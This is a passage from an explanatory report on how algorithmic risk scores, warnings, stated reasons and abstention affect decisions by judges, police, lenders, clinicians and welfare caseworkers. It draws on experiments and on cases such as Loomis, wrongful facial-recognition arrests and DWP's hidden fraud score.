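Some expert witnesses avoid percentages because they fear that the apparent precision would mislead a court. A range might address this concern. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested one with 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers across the United States. Each participant read about a defendant whose risk was given either as a single estimate of 30, 40 or 50 per cent or as a range of 30 to 50 per cent.

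The range made no difference to participants' decisions about release. They either interpreted the risk value in their own way or made up their own criteria for what counted as risky. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that participants needed more training in reading such results.

People could read "30 to 50 per cent" in at least three ways. They could take it as a precise result, because somebody has calculated both limits, or as a sign of doubt, and rely more on the rest of the file. They could also be cautious and treat it as 50 per cent. The experiment does not show which reading is most common. All three would have led to the same decisions if nobody would have decided differently at 30 per cent than at 50.

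In principle, the width of a range matters more for whether to get more evidence than for the decision itself. Suppose a court should impose supervision only above 45 per cent, and the defendant's risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 50. The average is 40, so the court should not impose supervision on this evidence. But the range crosses the cut-off, so it may be worth making a phone call or checking a record first. A judge who reads the range as its upper end will impose supervision immediately, and would have done better with a plain "40 per cent". If the cut-off were 10 or 90 per cent, the whole range would be on one side of it, so knowing the range would not change the decision.

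A display would also have to show what the range covers. It could be statistical uncertainty about how often people with this score reoffend, differences between the estimates of equally good models, or the spread of risk among everyone in the same category. These call for different responses. More data might reduce the statistical uncertainty, for example, but would not make the people in a broad category more alike.

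### Scurich's case against labels

In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, Scurich argues that experts should stop describing people as low, medium or high risk. He makes three main points:

1. Nobody agrees on what probability "high risk" means.
2. Sorting a continuous estimate into categories does not make it predict any better.
3. The boundary between categories depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is a value judgement that belongs to the jury.

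McPhee and colleagues' results strongly support the first point. The second matters less because labels are meant to make predictions easier to use, not more accurate.

The third point is the most important for institutions. An expert who calls a 31 per cent risk "high" has partly answered the question of whether 31 per cent is enough to justify confinement. Varela and colleagues, whose experiment favoured labels in some respects, also warn that an expert who uses labels may implicitly recommend what the court should do.

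Percentages also depend on the choice of sample, which readers may not notice. The 31.2 per cent in Varela and colleagues' experiment came from a sample of high-risk offenders. In a routine sample, the five-year rate for the same score of 6 was 14.7 per cent. The checklist's workbook suggests using routine-sample rates for most evaluations. Hogan and Olver (2021), in *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, add that people misread percentages and risk ratios as well as labels. Scurich accepts that other formats have limitations, but does not think these limitations justify continuing to use labels.

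### Standardised levels

Another response is to keep the labels and give them fixed meanings. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, argue for this because practitioners and courts overwhelmingly prefer categories, and the same label can mean different things in different tools. They cite a study of 468 men in which, in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, five tools for predicting sexual reoffending all agreed on who was high or low risk.

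The Justice Center of the Council of State Governments, an American organisation, designed a system with five levels. Each has a range of reoffending rates, a description of the person's likely problems and advice on treatment and supervision. The Static-99R's developers later adapted it to their tool:

| Level | Any reoffending within two years, original system | Static-99R score |
|---|---|---|
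| I | Under 5% | −3 or −2 |
| II | 5% to 30% | −1 or 0 |
| III | 30% to 49% | 1 to 3 |
| IV | 50% to 84% | 4 or 5 (IVa), 6 or more (IVb) |
| V | 85% or more | Not used |

Blais and colleagues report that the Static-99R and a closely related tool put people in the same category more often under the new standardised five-level system. They also fitted four of the five levels to a tool for predicting any new offence, using data on 2,390 men. No score was high enough for Level V, and men at Level I had more problems than the researchers expected from the system's description.

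Hogan and Olver found less agreement when they compared the Static-99R with a more detailed tool that also considers treatment needs and progress. The two tools gave the same risk level for just over a third of 1,404 men convicted of sexual offences.

The same level can also mean very different risks. A man with a Static-99R score of 1 is at Level III, and his chance of another sexual offence within five years is 3.8 per cent in the routine sample. In the original system, Level III means a 30 to 49 per cent chance of any new offence within two years. Neither figure is wrong, because they measure different outcomes, but a judge who had learned the original system could easily overestimate this man's risk.

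A new set of labels can also affect people whose scores have not changed. Hogan and Olver describe a treatment programme in which 45 per cent of participants would have moved from the lowest of five categories to Level III. Probation officers used these assessments to decide on compulsory treatment and closer supervision. An agency that adopts standard levels therefore needs to check which consequences its rules attach to each level.

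### Jurors, professionals and real decisions

It would be easy to conclude from these experiments that wording sways jurors but not professionals. The comparisons were different, however:

| Experiment | Participants | Formats compared | What the wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varela and colleagues | 211 people called for jury duty | Label, relative risk or rate | Perceived risk of the high scorer |
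| Krauss and colleagues | Mock jurors | Label or number | Perceived risk, and whether the risk level affected verdicts |
| Batastini and colleagues | 155 former jurors | Label, treatment needs, number or a combination | Perceived risk, but not sentencing or release |
| Slovic and colleagues | Forensic clinicians | Frequency or percentage | Perceived risk and discharge decisions |
| Ruback and colleagues | 200 court practitioners | Amount of detail, table or graph | Almost nothing |
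| Zottola and colleagues | 246 pretrial court staff | Frequency or percentage, success or failure | No change in release recommendations |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 298 pretrial practitioners | Single number or range | No change in release decisions |

The experiments with jurors compared labels with numbers, while those with professionals compared different ways of showing numbers. Judges might respond to "high risk" much as jurors do. Training alone does not seem to prevent such effects. In a Geneva survey of doctors and recently hospitalised patients, reported in I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011), both groups thought a treatment worked best when they read the relative reduction in deaths and worst when they read survival rates. Answers were most accurate when both kinds of figure were shown together.

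The experiments on risk scores all concerned crime or violence. People have strong beliefs about sex offenders, and may be more willing to accept a percentage for the risk of a wrong benefit payment or a missed loan instalment.

Experiments with written cases probably exaggerate the effect of wording in one respect, because participants have to read the result and have little else to go on. Child protection workers in Colorado, by contrast, had a percentage on their screens and did not discuss it. But participants in an experiment do not face blame for a bad outcome, and might follow a "high risk" label more readily if they did.

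For now, the best-supported change is to put a rate beside any label and state the outcome and time period the rate covers. This should make some readers less likely to overestimate the risk, though it may not change what they do. An agency that can randomise access to a score, as in the Colorado, Wisconsin and Utah trials, could just as easily randomise how the score is worded and measure the effect on real decisions.

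## Warnings and stated reasons attached to a score

An agency can attach a warning or a stated reason to a score without changing the score. A warning describes the limits of the tool and is usually the same for everyone, while a stated reason, such as "recent missed payments", concerns one person. American courts and police departments have mostly relied on warnings, while American credit law requires reasons.

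### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with results from COMPAS, the tool later at the centre of the fairness dispute in Florida. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes a bar chart on which Loomis scored high, on scales of 1 to 10, for three risks: reoffending before trial, reoffending at all and reoffending violently.

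The background report contained a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

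Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody could check a secret method, that the score described a group rather than him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. The trial judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. The judge's statement is weak evidence, because people are poor at knowing what they would have done without information they have already seen.

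The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. In practice the permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes, partly from a score, that supervision would be unsafe has few options except prison.

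The court also required every background report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and five cautions:

1. The developer treats its method as a trade secret, so it does not disclose how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
2. The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
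4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
5. The developer designed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

All five cautions are reasonable, but none includes guidance on what a judge should do with a score of 8. The list leaves out how many people with that score reoffend and whether the true risk is likely to be higher or lower. A judge who took every caution seriously could ignore the score, discount it a little or use it as before.

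Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction the main opinion had blurred. Justice Abrahamson, in her own separate opinion, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She also wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" and criticised her colleagues for refusing a written submission from the developer, even though the hearing provided few answers about how COMPAS worked.

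Besides its cautions about the tool, the court required judges to state the other factors that independently support the sentence. An appeal court can check whether a judge has stated these factors, but not whether the judge has thought about a caution. In 2021 a Wisconsin appeal court reversed a sentence in *State v. Bolstad* because the trial judge had not properly explained it, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025).

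Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the Supreme Court eased its own worries about COMPAS without reducing the harm, because it assumed that judges who knew about the problems would correct for them. Other researchers have since tested that assumption.

### An experiment with the cautions

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who decided whether to grant bail in fifty past cases. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years, so they could measure whether the warnings improved the participants' judgement.

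According to the summary in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend. The warnings did not change participants' bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

The researchers then varied the experiment in several ways:

| Change to the experiment | Result |
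|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language, with the tool's low accuracy stated | Essentially the same |
| No first decision before seeing the prediction | Warnings still did not affect bail |
| More cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
| Feedback after decisions, and payment for being right | Small effect, weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

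The last result is the most worrying, because a sufficiently forceful warning did make people resist the tool, but in the wrong cases. A general warning doesn't help readers tell good predictions from bad ones, so there is no reason to expect them to resist the bad ones in particular.

A warning can change someone's risk estimate without changing her decision. Someone who would refuse bail above a 50 per cent risk will still refuse it if a warning lowers her estimate from 70 to 60 per cent. The warning would change her decision only in cases near her cut-off. Participants may also have decided partly on other grounds, such as how serious the charge was.

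There may also have been little over-reliance for the warnings to correct. In an earlier experiment, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked laypeople to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a computer's prediction and let them change their answer. Participants were told that the program was right about 68 per cent of defendants. Its prediction had only a small effect, mostly moving them towards expecting no new crime. They did not follow the program more when they were shown after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, or when they were paid for correct answers. They did follow it more when they were paid to agree with it. An official who expects trouble for disagreeing with a score has a similar incentive, and a written warning about the tool's limits does not remove it.

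### Whether judges would respond differently

Judges might make better use of a caution about an untested national sample than laypeople would, because they know the law, have seen many defendants and must justify their decisions. But judges also read the same cautions in every report, which makes them easy to skip. The participants saw the caution during a single experiment, when it was new to them.

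Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested laypeople rather than judges because judges differ in their experience with such tools and come from courts with different attitudes to jail, which would make the effect of the advice harder to isolate. The drawback is that laypeople have nothing at stake. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that participants in many such studies only make predictions, while experts make actual decisions, but argues that the results can still reveal general patterns.

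The Wisconsin court was ruling on sentencing, while the experiment was about bail. Judges consider punishment as well as risk when they sentence someone, so a change in their estimate of risk might affect a sentence even less than it affects a bail decision.

The cautions probably do little to change judges' decisions either. In the Wisconsin and Utah bail trials, judges agreed with a recommendation only about six percentage points more often when they could see it, so a warning could not reduce the recommendation's influence by much. But nobody has tested this by randomly giving the cautions to some judges and not others, and such a trial would be cheap to run.

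### Facial recognition matches as "leads"

Facial recognition better shows how warnings work in practice, because many American police departments tell officers that a match is only a lead. The software compares a suspect's picture with a database of photographs and returns the people who look similar. A match presents the same problem as a risk score, even though it isn't a forecast, because a detective can treat a likeness as an identification.

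A percentage can make it easier to treat a score as a verdict. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, after software flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. AI Directory reports that the system returned a "93 percent match", which according to his lawsuit measured how similar the software rated the pictures, not how likely they were to show the same man. Suppose one innocent person in 50,000 looks enough like the culprit to score 93 percent. A search of 250,000 photographs would return about five innocent people, even if the culprit was not in the database. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses the police of letting the system "stand in for an investigation".

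The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the broadest investigation of what officers do with such matches. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used the technology and obtained arrest records from 40 of them. Only 23 provided records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

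These 23 departments are not a random sample, and the records do not show how often a match was wrong. Officers elsewhere may have followed the notice and quietly dropped bad leads. The Post also describes federal investigators backing up matches with phone locations and social media posts after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The notice did not end the practice it was meant to prevent, but nobody knows how many arrests it averted.

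In St. Louis, the policy told officers that facial recognition results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". A detective there used a blurry image of a face half hidden by a hood and a surgical mask to search for one of two men who had beaten a security guard on a train platform. The software returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent link to the scene.

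The detective did then look for more evidence. Eight months after the attack, officers showed photographs of six men to the victim, who had a brain injury and had told them he remembered almost nothing. He put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to someone else. An officer kept asking questions and suggested he imagine the men in a stocking cap. The victim then chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

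Formally, the match was not the sole basis for the arrest. But the line-up existed only because of the match, so it could not be much of a check. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that officers who obey the warning in this way can make an unreliable result even less reliable.

Suppose other evidence puts the chance that a suspect is guilty at 50 per cent, and a witness would pick him out of a line-up 80 per cent of the time if he is guilty and 10 per cent of the time if he is innocent. If the witness picks him, the chance that he is guilty rises to 89 per cent. But if software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 70 per cent of the time even if he is innocent, and being picked would raise the chance of guilt only to 53 per cent.

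Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests by 2026, at least seven of which followed line-ups of this kind. Their count omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case is described below, and Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days in 2024. The software correctly identified Vernau in the picture, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer, and a warning about false matches would not have caught that mistake.

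A warning can also disappear as a match passes from one person to another. A bank investigator looking into frauds at Maryland branches emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first case. She spent six months in jail. This is the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. The last detectives had no reason to be cautious about a software match because they didn't know there was one.

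Angela Lipps also spent six months in jail. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained a warrant for her arrest, and US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reported that she is suing for $10 million.

### Requiring independent evidence

In St. Louis, the instruction "Do not use this as the sole basis for a decision" worked like a warning, because the case still moved forward when the detective ignored its purpose. A procedural rule needs someone who will refuse to take the next step until the evidence is there.

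Detroit adopted a rule of this kind in 2024 when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested over stolen watches. Officers must now find independent evidence before they ask for an arrest warrant, and according to Yu and Wessler, a facial recognition lead plus a line-up is not enough. Indiana law has a similar protection. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in warrants, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

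Judges can enforce such a rule only if they know a match was involved. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that department policy already allowed matches to be used only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge saw good reason to think no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

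The Post had found four earlier or similar arrests in Florence made without independent corroboration. One of the people arrested pleaded guilty to theft, which illustrates that under a strict rule, police will sometimes have to leave a guilty person alone because a match is all they have. The local prosecutor defended letting officers use "common sense".

There is more evidence that warnings fail than that procedural rules succeed. Yu and Wessler's list has three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement. But three years passed between the second and third under the old rules, so about two years without another is weak evidence that the new rules work. The better argument for the rule is that a detective can read a warning and proceed anyway, but cannot arrest someone on a warrant that nobody will request. Allegheny County's approval requirement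 and Kentucky's bail law also suggest that small changes in procedure can change decisions, though not necessarily for the better.

### The reasons lenders must give

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders may refuse an applicant because of a score, but they cannot give failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason. They must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation's official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

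With a simple points system, a lender can derive the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with other people's. The commentary accepts comparisons with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with all applicants. In this invented example the cut-off is 200 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
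| Recent payments | 25 | 60 | 62 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 48 |
| Share of credit limit used | 45 | 50 | 70 |
| Income | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 205 | 230 |

Recent missed payments are the main reason under both comparisons. Under the first comparison, the next reason is a short credit history, where she is 20 points behind. Under the second, it is using too much of her credit limit, where she is 25 points behind. Both answers are permissible, but they would lead her to do different things.

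More complex models do not give each factor a fixed number of points, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment and a short credit history. The risk of default would be 10 per cent with neither factor, 12 with only the missed payment, 14 with only the short history, and 30 with both. Adding the missed payment first raises the risk by 2 percentage points, and adding it second raises it by 16, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. The short history's value is 11, and the two values add up to the full increase of 20.

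The short history therefore comes first on the list of reasons. But the values do not show what would happen if the applicant fixed one of the problems. Removing the missed payment would reduce her risk by 16 points, not 9. A reason explains how the model reached a score, but applicants could easily mistake it for advice on how to improve the score.

Reasons are still more useful to the person scored than a general warning. If the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute an entry that belongs to somebody else. She may also be able to explain a missed payment or apply to a lender that cares less about it. She usually won't learn how far she fell short or whether fixing the first problem listed would be enough. The European ruling on Dun & Bradstreet suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which could give them more useful information.

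The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau can easily withdraw circulars, and it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

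### Whether explanations make officials more careful

The reasons for a credit score go to the applicant. An agency could also show reasons to the official to help her notice bad ones, but experiments suggest that this can backfire.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

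Seeing how a model works can also distract people from its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see a simple model's inner workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

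Explanations did help in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues. In five studies with 731 people, an AI suggested ways out of mazes. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. They had less reason to check when checking took as much effort as solving the maze.

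None of these participants was deciding about anyone's liberty or income, and people can confirm the right answer to a maze by looking, which a judge cannot do with a forecast of reoffending. A judge may find it easy to check "young, with two earlier arrests" against the file, but confirming both facts does not show whether the defendant will commit another crime, and it might only make the score more persuasive.

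Fraud and error checks are more promising, because they concern something that has already happened. A reason such as "Employer's records show wages for the week of 4 May" directs a caseworker to a payslip and gives the claimant something definite to answer, but "Claim pattern resembles past errors" does neither. If a model can produce only the second kind of reason, showing it is unlikely to help the caseworker, who would do better to start from the claimant's documents.

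## Giving no score, hiding the score, or showing it later

An agency could keep the score off a caseworker's screen if she would do better to start from the claimant's documents. In abstention, the model gives no score when its uncertainty is too high, which removes the scores most likely to be wrong. In withholding, the model produces a score, but the institution does not show it to the official who decides, even if it is accurate. In delayed display, the official sees the score only after recording her own judgement.

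### When a model should abstain

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the theory of abstention to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs d, which might be the price of having a person look at the case. If the model's most likely answer has probability p, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

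d < 1 − p, or equivalently p < 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the model should abstain whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 80 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, it should abstain for any risk between 20 and 80 per cent. If d is 0.5 or more, the model never abstains on such a question, because the more likely of the two answers always has a probability of at least 50 per cent.

In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, 22 per cent of the 6,300 flagged people were receiving the wrong amount, so a flagged payment was still 78 per cent likely to be right. If the model gave all 6,300 that probability, it would abstain on them, clear the other 93,700 and never classify a payment as wrong. DWP handles advances similarly, paying most requests automatically and sending the high-risk ones to staff.

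Chow's rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but in the earlier example of stopping someone's payments, wrongly stopping them had a weight of 9 and wrongly continuing them a weight of 1. If abstaining has a weight of 0.5, the model should recommend paying when the score is below 50 per cent, recommend stopping when it is above about 94 per cent, and abstain in between. In the top band, someone could lose their payments because of a score alone. An agency could remove that band, so that the model could clear a case or refer it to a person but never decide against the claimant.

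Like the cost rule, Chow's rule works only with calibrated probabilities.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses the same d for every case, although officials are better at some cases than others. In learning to defer, the model also estimates h, the chance that the official would get this particular case right. If her time costs c, deferring to her costs c + (1 − h) on average. That is cheaper than answering when

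h − c > p

The two rules can disagree in both directions, as in these invented cases with c = 0.05:

| Case | Model right (p) | Official right (h) | Chow's rule, d = 0.2 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant has sent bank statements the model cannot use | 85% | 98% | Answer | Defer |
| Old claim with few surviving records | 70% | 60% | Abstain | Answer |

The second case is uncomfortable because the model gives an answer despite its low confidence, on the ground that the official would do worse. For a decision about someone's income, getting more evidence would be better than accepting either the model's answer or the official's.

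To estimate h, an agency needs past cases in which it knows both what the official decided and what was true. Welfare agencies often know only the decision. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses payment, so its measure can't detect employees' mistakes. An agency would need someone else to recheck a sample of its employees' decisions.

Bondi and colleagues had better data: photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, where several volunteers had already agreed whether each picture contained an animal. The system deferred to a person when the score fell in a range where the model was less accurate than an individual volunteer, which happened for about 1 per cent of pictures. The model classified 97.8 per cent of the other pictures correctly, but only 57.7 per cent of the deferred ones. The researchers estimated that having people check only the deferred pictures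 would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to 3. But such calculations assume that people will judge deferred pictures as well as they judged pictures before any AI was involved.

### Lists of possible answers

A model can also list every answer it cannot rule out. Conformal prediction is a way of making such lists with an error rate, α, that the agency chooses. A common version works like this:

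1. The agency sets aside n past cases with known answers, which it did not use to train the model.
2. For each case, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. It puts the results in order, from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is q.
4. For a new case, it lists every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

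Suppose the agency sets aside 99 cases and accepts a 10 per cent error rate. Then q is the 90th result, which might be 0.75, and the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 25 per cent. For one claim, the model gives 55 per cent to "payment is right", 30 to "claimant's honest mistake", 10 to "official's error" and 5 to "fraud". The caseworker sees the first two. If the agency accepted only a 1 per cent error rate, q would be the largest result, perhaps 0.92. The cutoff would then fall to 8 per cent, and the list would also include "official's error". As *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains, more confidence requires a longer list.

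If new cases come from the same population as the old ones, at least 90 per cent of the lists made with a 10 per cent error rate will contain the true answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a patient whose list contains diseases B and D at a 95 per cent confidence level, and describes this as a 95 per cent probability that the patient has one of the two. However, the guarantee is about the average, so lists for patients with unusual symptoms could be right much less often if lists for other patients were right more often.

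Rare outcomes cause a worse problem. When 2 per cent of payments are wrong, listing only "payment is right" for every claimant would be correct 98 per cent of the time. This would stay within a 5 per cent error rate but miss all 2,000 wrong payments. The agency can set a separate threshold for each answer, so that "wrong" appears on the list for at least 95 per cent of wrong payments. Many people with the right payment would then have both answers on their list, which amounts to an abstention.

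*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites experiments by Straitouri, Cresswell, Zhang and their colleagues in which these lists helped people make decisions. It also says the method has had less practical impact than its technical progress suggests. The reason it gives is that institutions usually want to control the harm from a decision, and a prediction is only a step towards that. A caseworker who reads "right, or honest mistake" still has to decide whether to ask for a payslip, though the list might discourage her from opening with an accusation.

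### How people respond to an abstention

Bondi and colleagues tested their assumption about people's behaviour on 198 participants recruited online. Each looked at 80 pictures on which the system had deferred, and saw one of four messages with each picture:

| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, plus its prediction | about 59% |

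The last two figures follow from the averages in the paper. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, and the researchers had chosen the pictures so that the model got half of them right. They suspect that when people knew the AI had deferred, they expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder.

Showing the prediction did harm because the pictures that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. When the model was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A system that abstains should therefore probably not show its tentative prediction. Bondi and colleagues do not expect exactly the same results in other tasks. Casework differs, for example, because a caseworker cannot find a missing payslip by looking harder at the file, as someone might find an animal in a photograph.

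A trial with hospital staff had a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, so each case involved three decisions about treatment. The clinicians did three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see all the AI's predictions or to see a version that hid the potentially harmful ones behind the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the decisions for which the system had marked the prediction as potentially harmful:

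| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment but did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. When the AI deferred, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that deferral did not mean this. Conditions still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had. However, the two groups differed in other ways, and the researchers did not test whether the gap between these increases was statistically significant.

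Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase. But the trial's design also favored abstention, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and made the system hide every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

The finding matters most for screens that show several scores together. According to UKAuthority, DWP has piloted separate models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing. If a screen showed three of these scores and left the fourth blank, a caseworker might forget to check that issue. The claimant would benefit at first but could later have to repay the money.

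Officials could also read a blank as suspicious, and under Chow's rule they would often have reason to. When the base rate is 2 per cent, a model that abstains when its estimate is between 20 and 80 per cent does so only for people at least ten times as likely as average to be receiving the wrong amount. But a model may also abstain because it has too little data on people like the claimant, as Rotterdam's could have done for the under-27s, in which case the blank is no evidence against her. The screen should distinguish "the records point both ways" from "the model has too little data on cases like this".

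A model may also abstain more often for some groups than for others. Suppose it abstains on 4 per cent of 9,000 older claimants and 30 per cent of 1,000 younger ones. Of the 660 people affected, 300 are young. Younger claimants are a tenth of the total but 45 per cent of those who have to wait for a person, and an agency would miss this if it looked only at the overall abstention rate of 6.6 per cent. Waiting longer for money is a clear disadvantage, although a careful review by someone who can ask questions may be better than a bad score. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, whose work Bondi and colleagues summarise, proposed learning to defer partly as a way to make decisions fairer. An agency can compare waiting times and errors between groups to find out whether abstaining is helping or harming the group it affects most.

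### Turnitin's asterisk

In 2023 Turnitin, whose software checks students' work for copying, added a detector that estimates what percentage of a document's text an AI wrote. False alarms were more common when that percentage was low, so Turnitin stopped showing results from 1 to 19 per cent. Teachers see an asterisk instead, with no highlighted passages.

This mixes abstention and withholding, since the software calculates a result but the company considers it too unreliable to show. Chow's rule could justify it. If 60 of every 100 documents in that range contained AI writing, a teacher who accused their authors would be wrong 40 times in 100.

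However, a teacher who knows the system can still tell that an asterisk means the detector found something, because a result of zero appears as a zero. Giving every document below 20 per cent the same mark would remove this hint, though some teachers might then read the mark as proof that the student wrote everything. A university could compare the two displays by randomly assigning one to each teacher and counting how many students the teachers in each group question.

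The display also changes sharply at the cut-off. A document at 19 per cent gets an asterisk, while one at 20 per cent gets a number and highlighted sentences, although the evidence is almost the same. The number is also easy to misread as the chance that the student cheated, when "45 per cent" is an estimate of how much of the text came from an AI.

### DWP's hidden score

DWP hides the Advances model's score from the employee who reviews the request and does not tell them that a model referred it. Investigators in Allegheny County do not see the child protection score either, but they know that a screener referred the family to them.

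Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* (2024) reported that caseworkers at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) do not see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove, a British group that brings legal challenges over technology, learned this while investigating whether the algorithm unfairly targeted disabled people. It started the investigation in 2021 with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People.

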